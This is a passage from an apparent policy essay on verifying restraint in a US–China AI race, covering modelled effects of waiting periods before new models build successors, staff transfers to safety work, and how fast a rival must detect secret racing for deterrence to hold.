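Different kinds of delay aren't equally valuable, even when they last the same amount of time. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models a modest delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

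| Restraint | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for every new model (60 to 90 days for automation) | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later, superintelligence 126 days later |

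These estimates all come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting models, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. But they suggest that a state could match another's six-week wait with its own and get far less in return than it gave. The estimate for automation also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If the rule covered only large ones, a developer could divide an advance into several smaller steps to avoid the wait.

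Delays are also hard to observe. The public learned of Anthropic's delay from Amodei, after the original start date had passed. A government that announced such a delay would have to convince its rival that it had planned to start earlier.

#### Safety spending

Safety spending can rise while development continues at full speed, so it measures contribution more than restraint. Moving staff from capabilities to safety is more informative because each transfer adds to safety work and takes something from capabilities. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is transferring more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to work such as alignment. Evaluators inside a company could check whether the employees had really changed jobs, but a foreign government couldn't tell from a budget.

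#### How quickly must a rival notice?

In the earlier temptation case, a state gets 2 in each round of joint restraint, 5 in each round it races undetected, and 0 once its rival races too. Suppose it discounts the future only because the race may end, with the same chance every month. Secret racing then gives it more than restraint if more than two fifths of the expected remaining race falls before detection, since 5 × 2/5 = 2. Because the monthly chance is constant, that fraction equals the probability that the race ends before the rival notices. The threat to resume racing therefore deters cheating only if this probability is at most 40%.

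| Time by which there is an even chance that the race has ended | Longest detection time that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 2 years | about 18 months |
| 1 year | about 9 months |
| 6 months | about 4 months |

If the race has several years to run, states could rely on counting new data centres, which take a long time to build. If it may end within months, a yearly safety budget comes too late. A chip count may also come too late, because a state can switch its existing chips to research much faster than it can build a data centre. The two states would then need inspectors who could see what the chips were doing from week to week. Nothing that Washington and Beijing announced in September or November provides for inspections.
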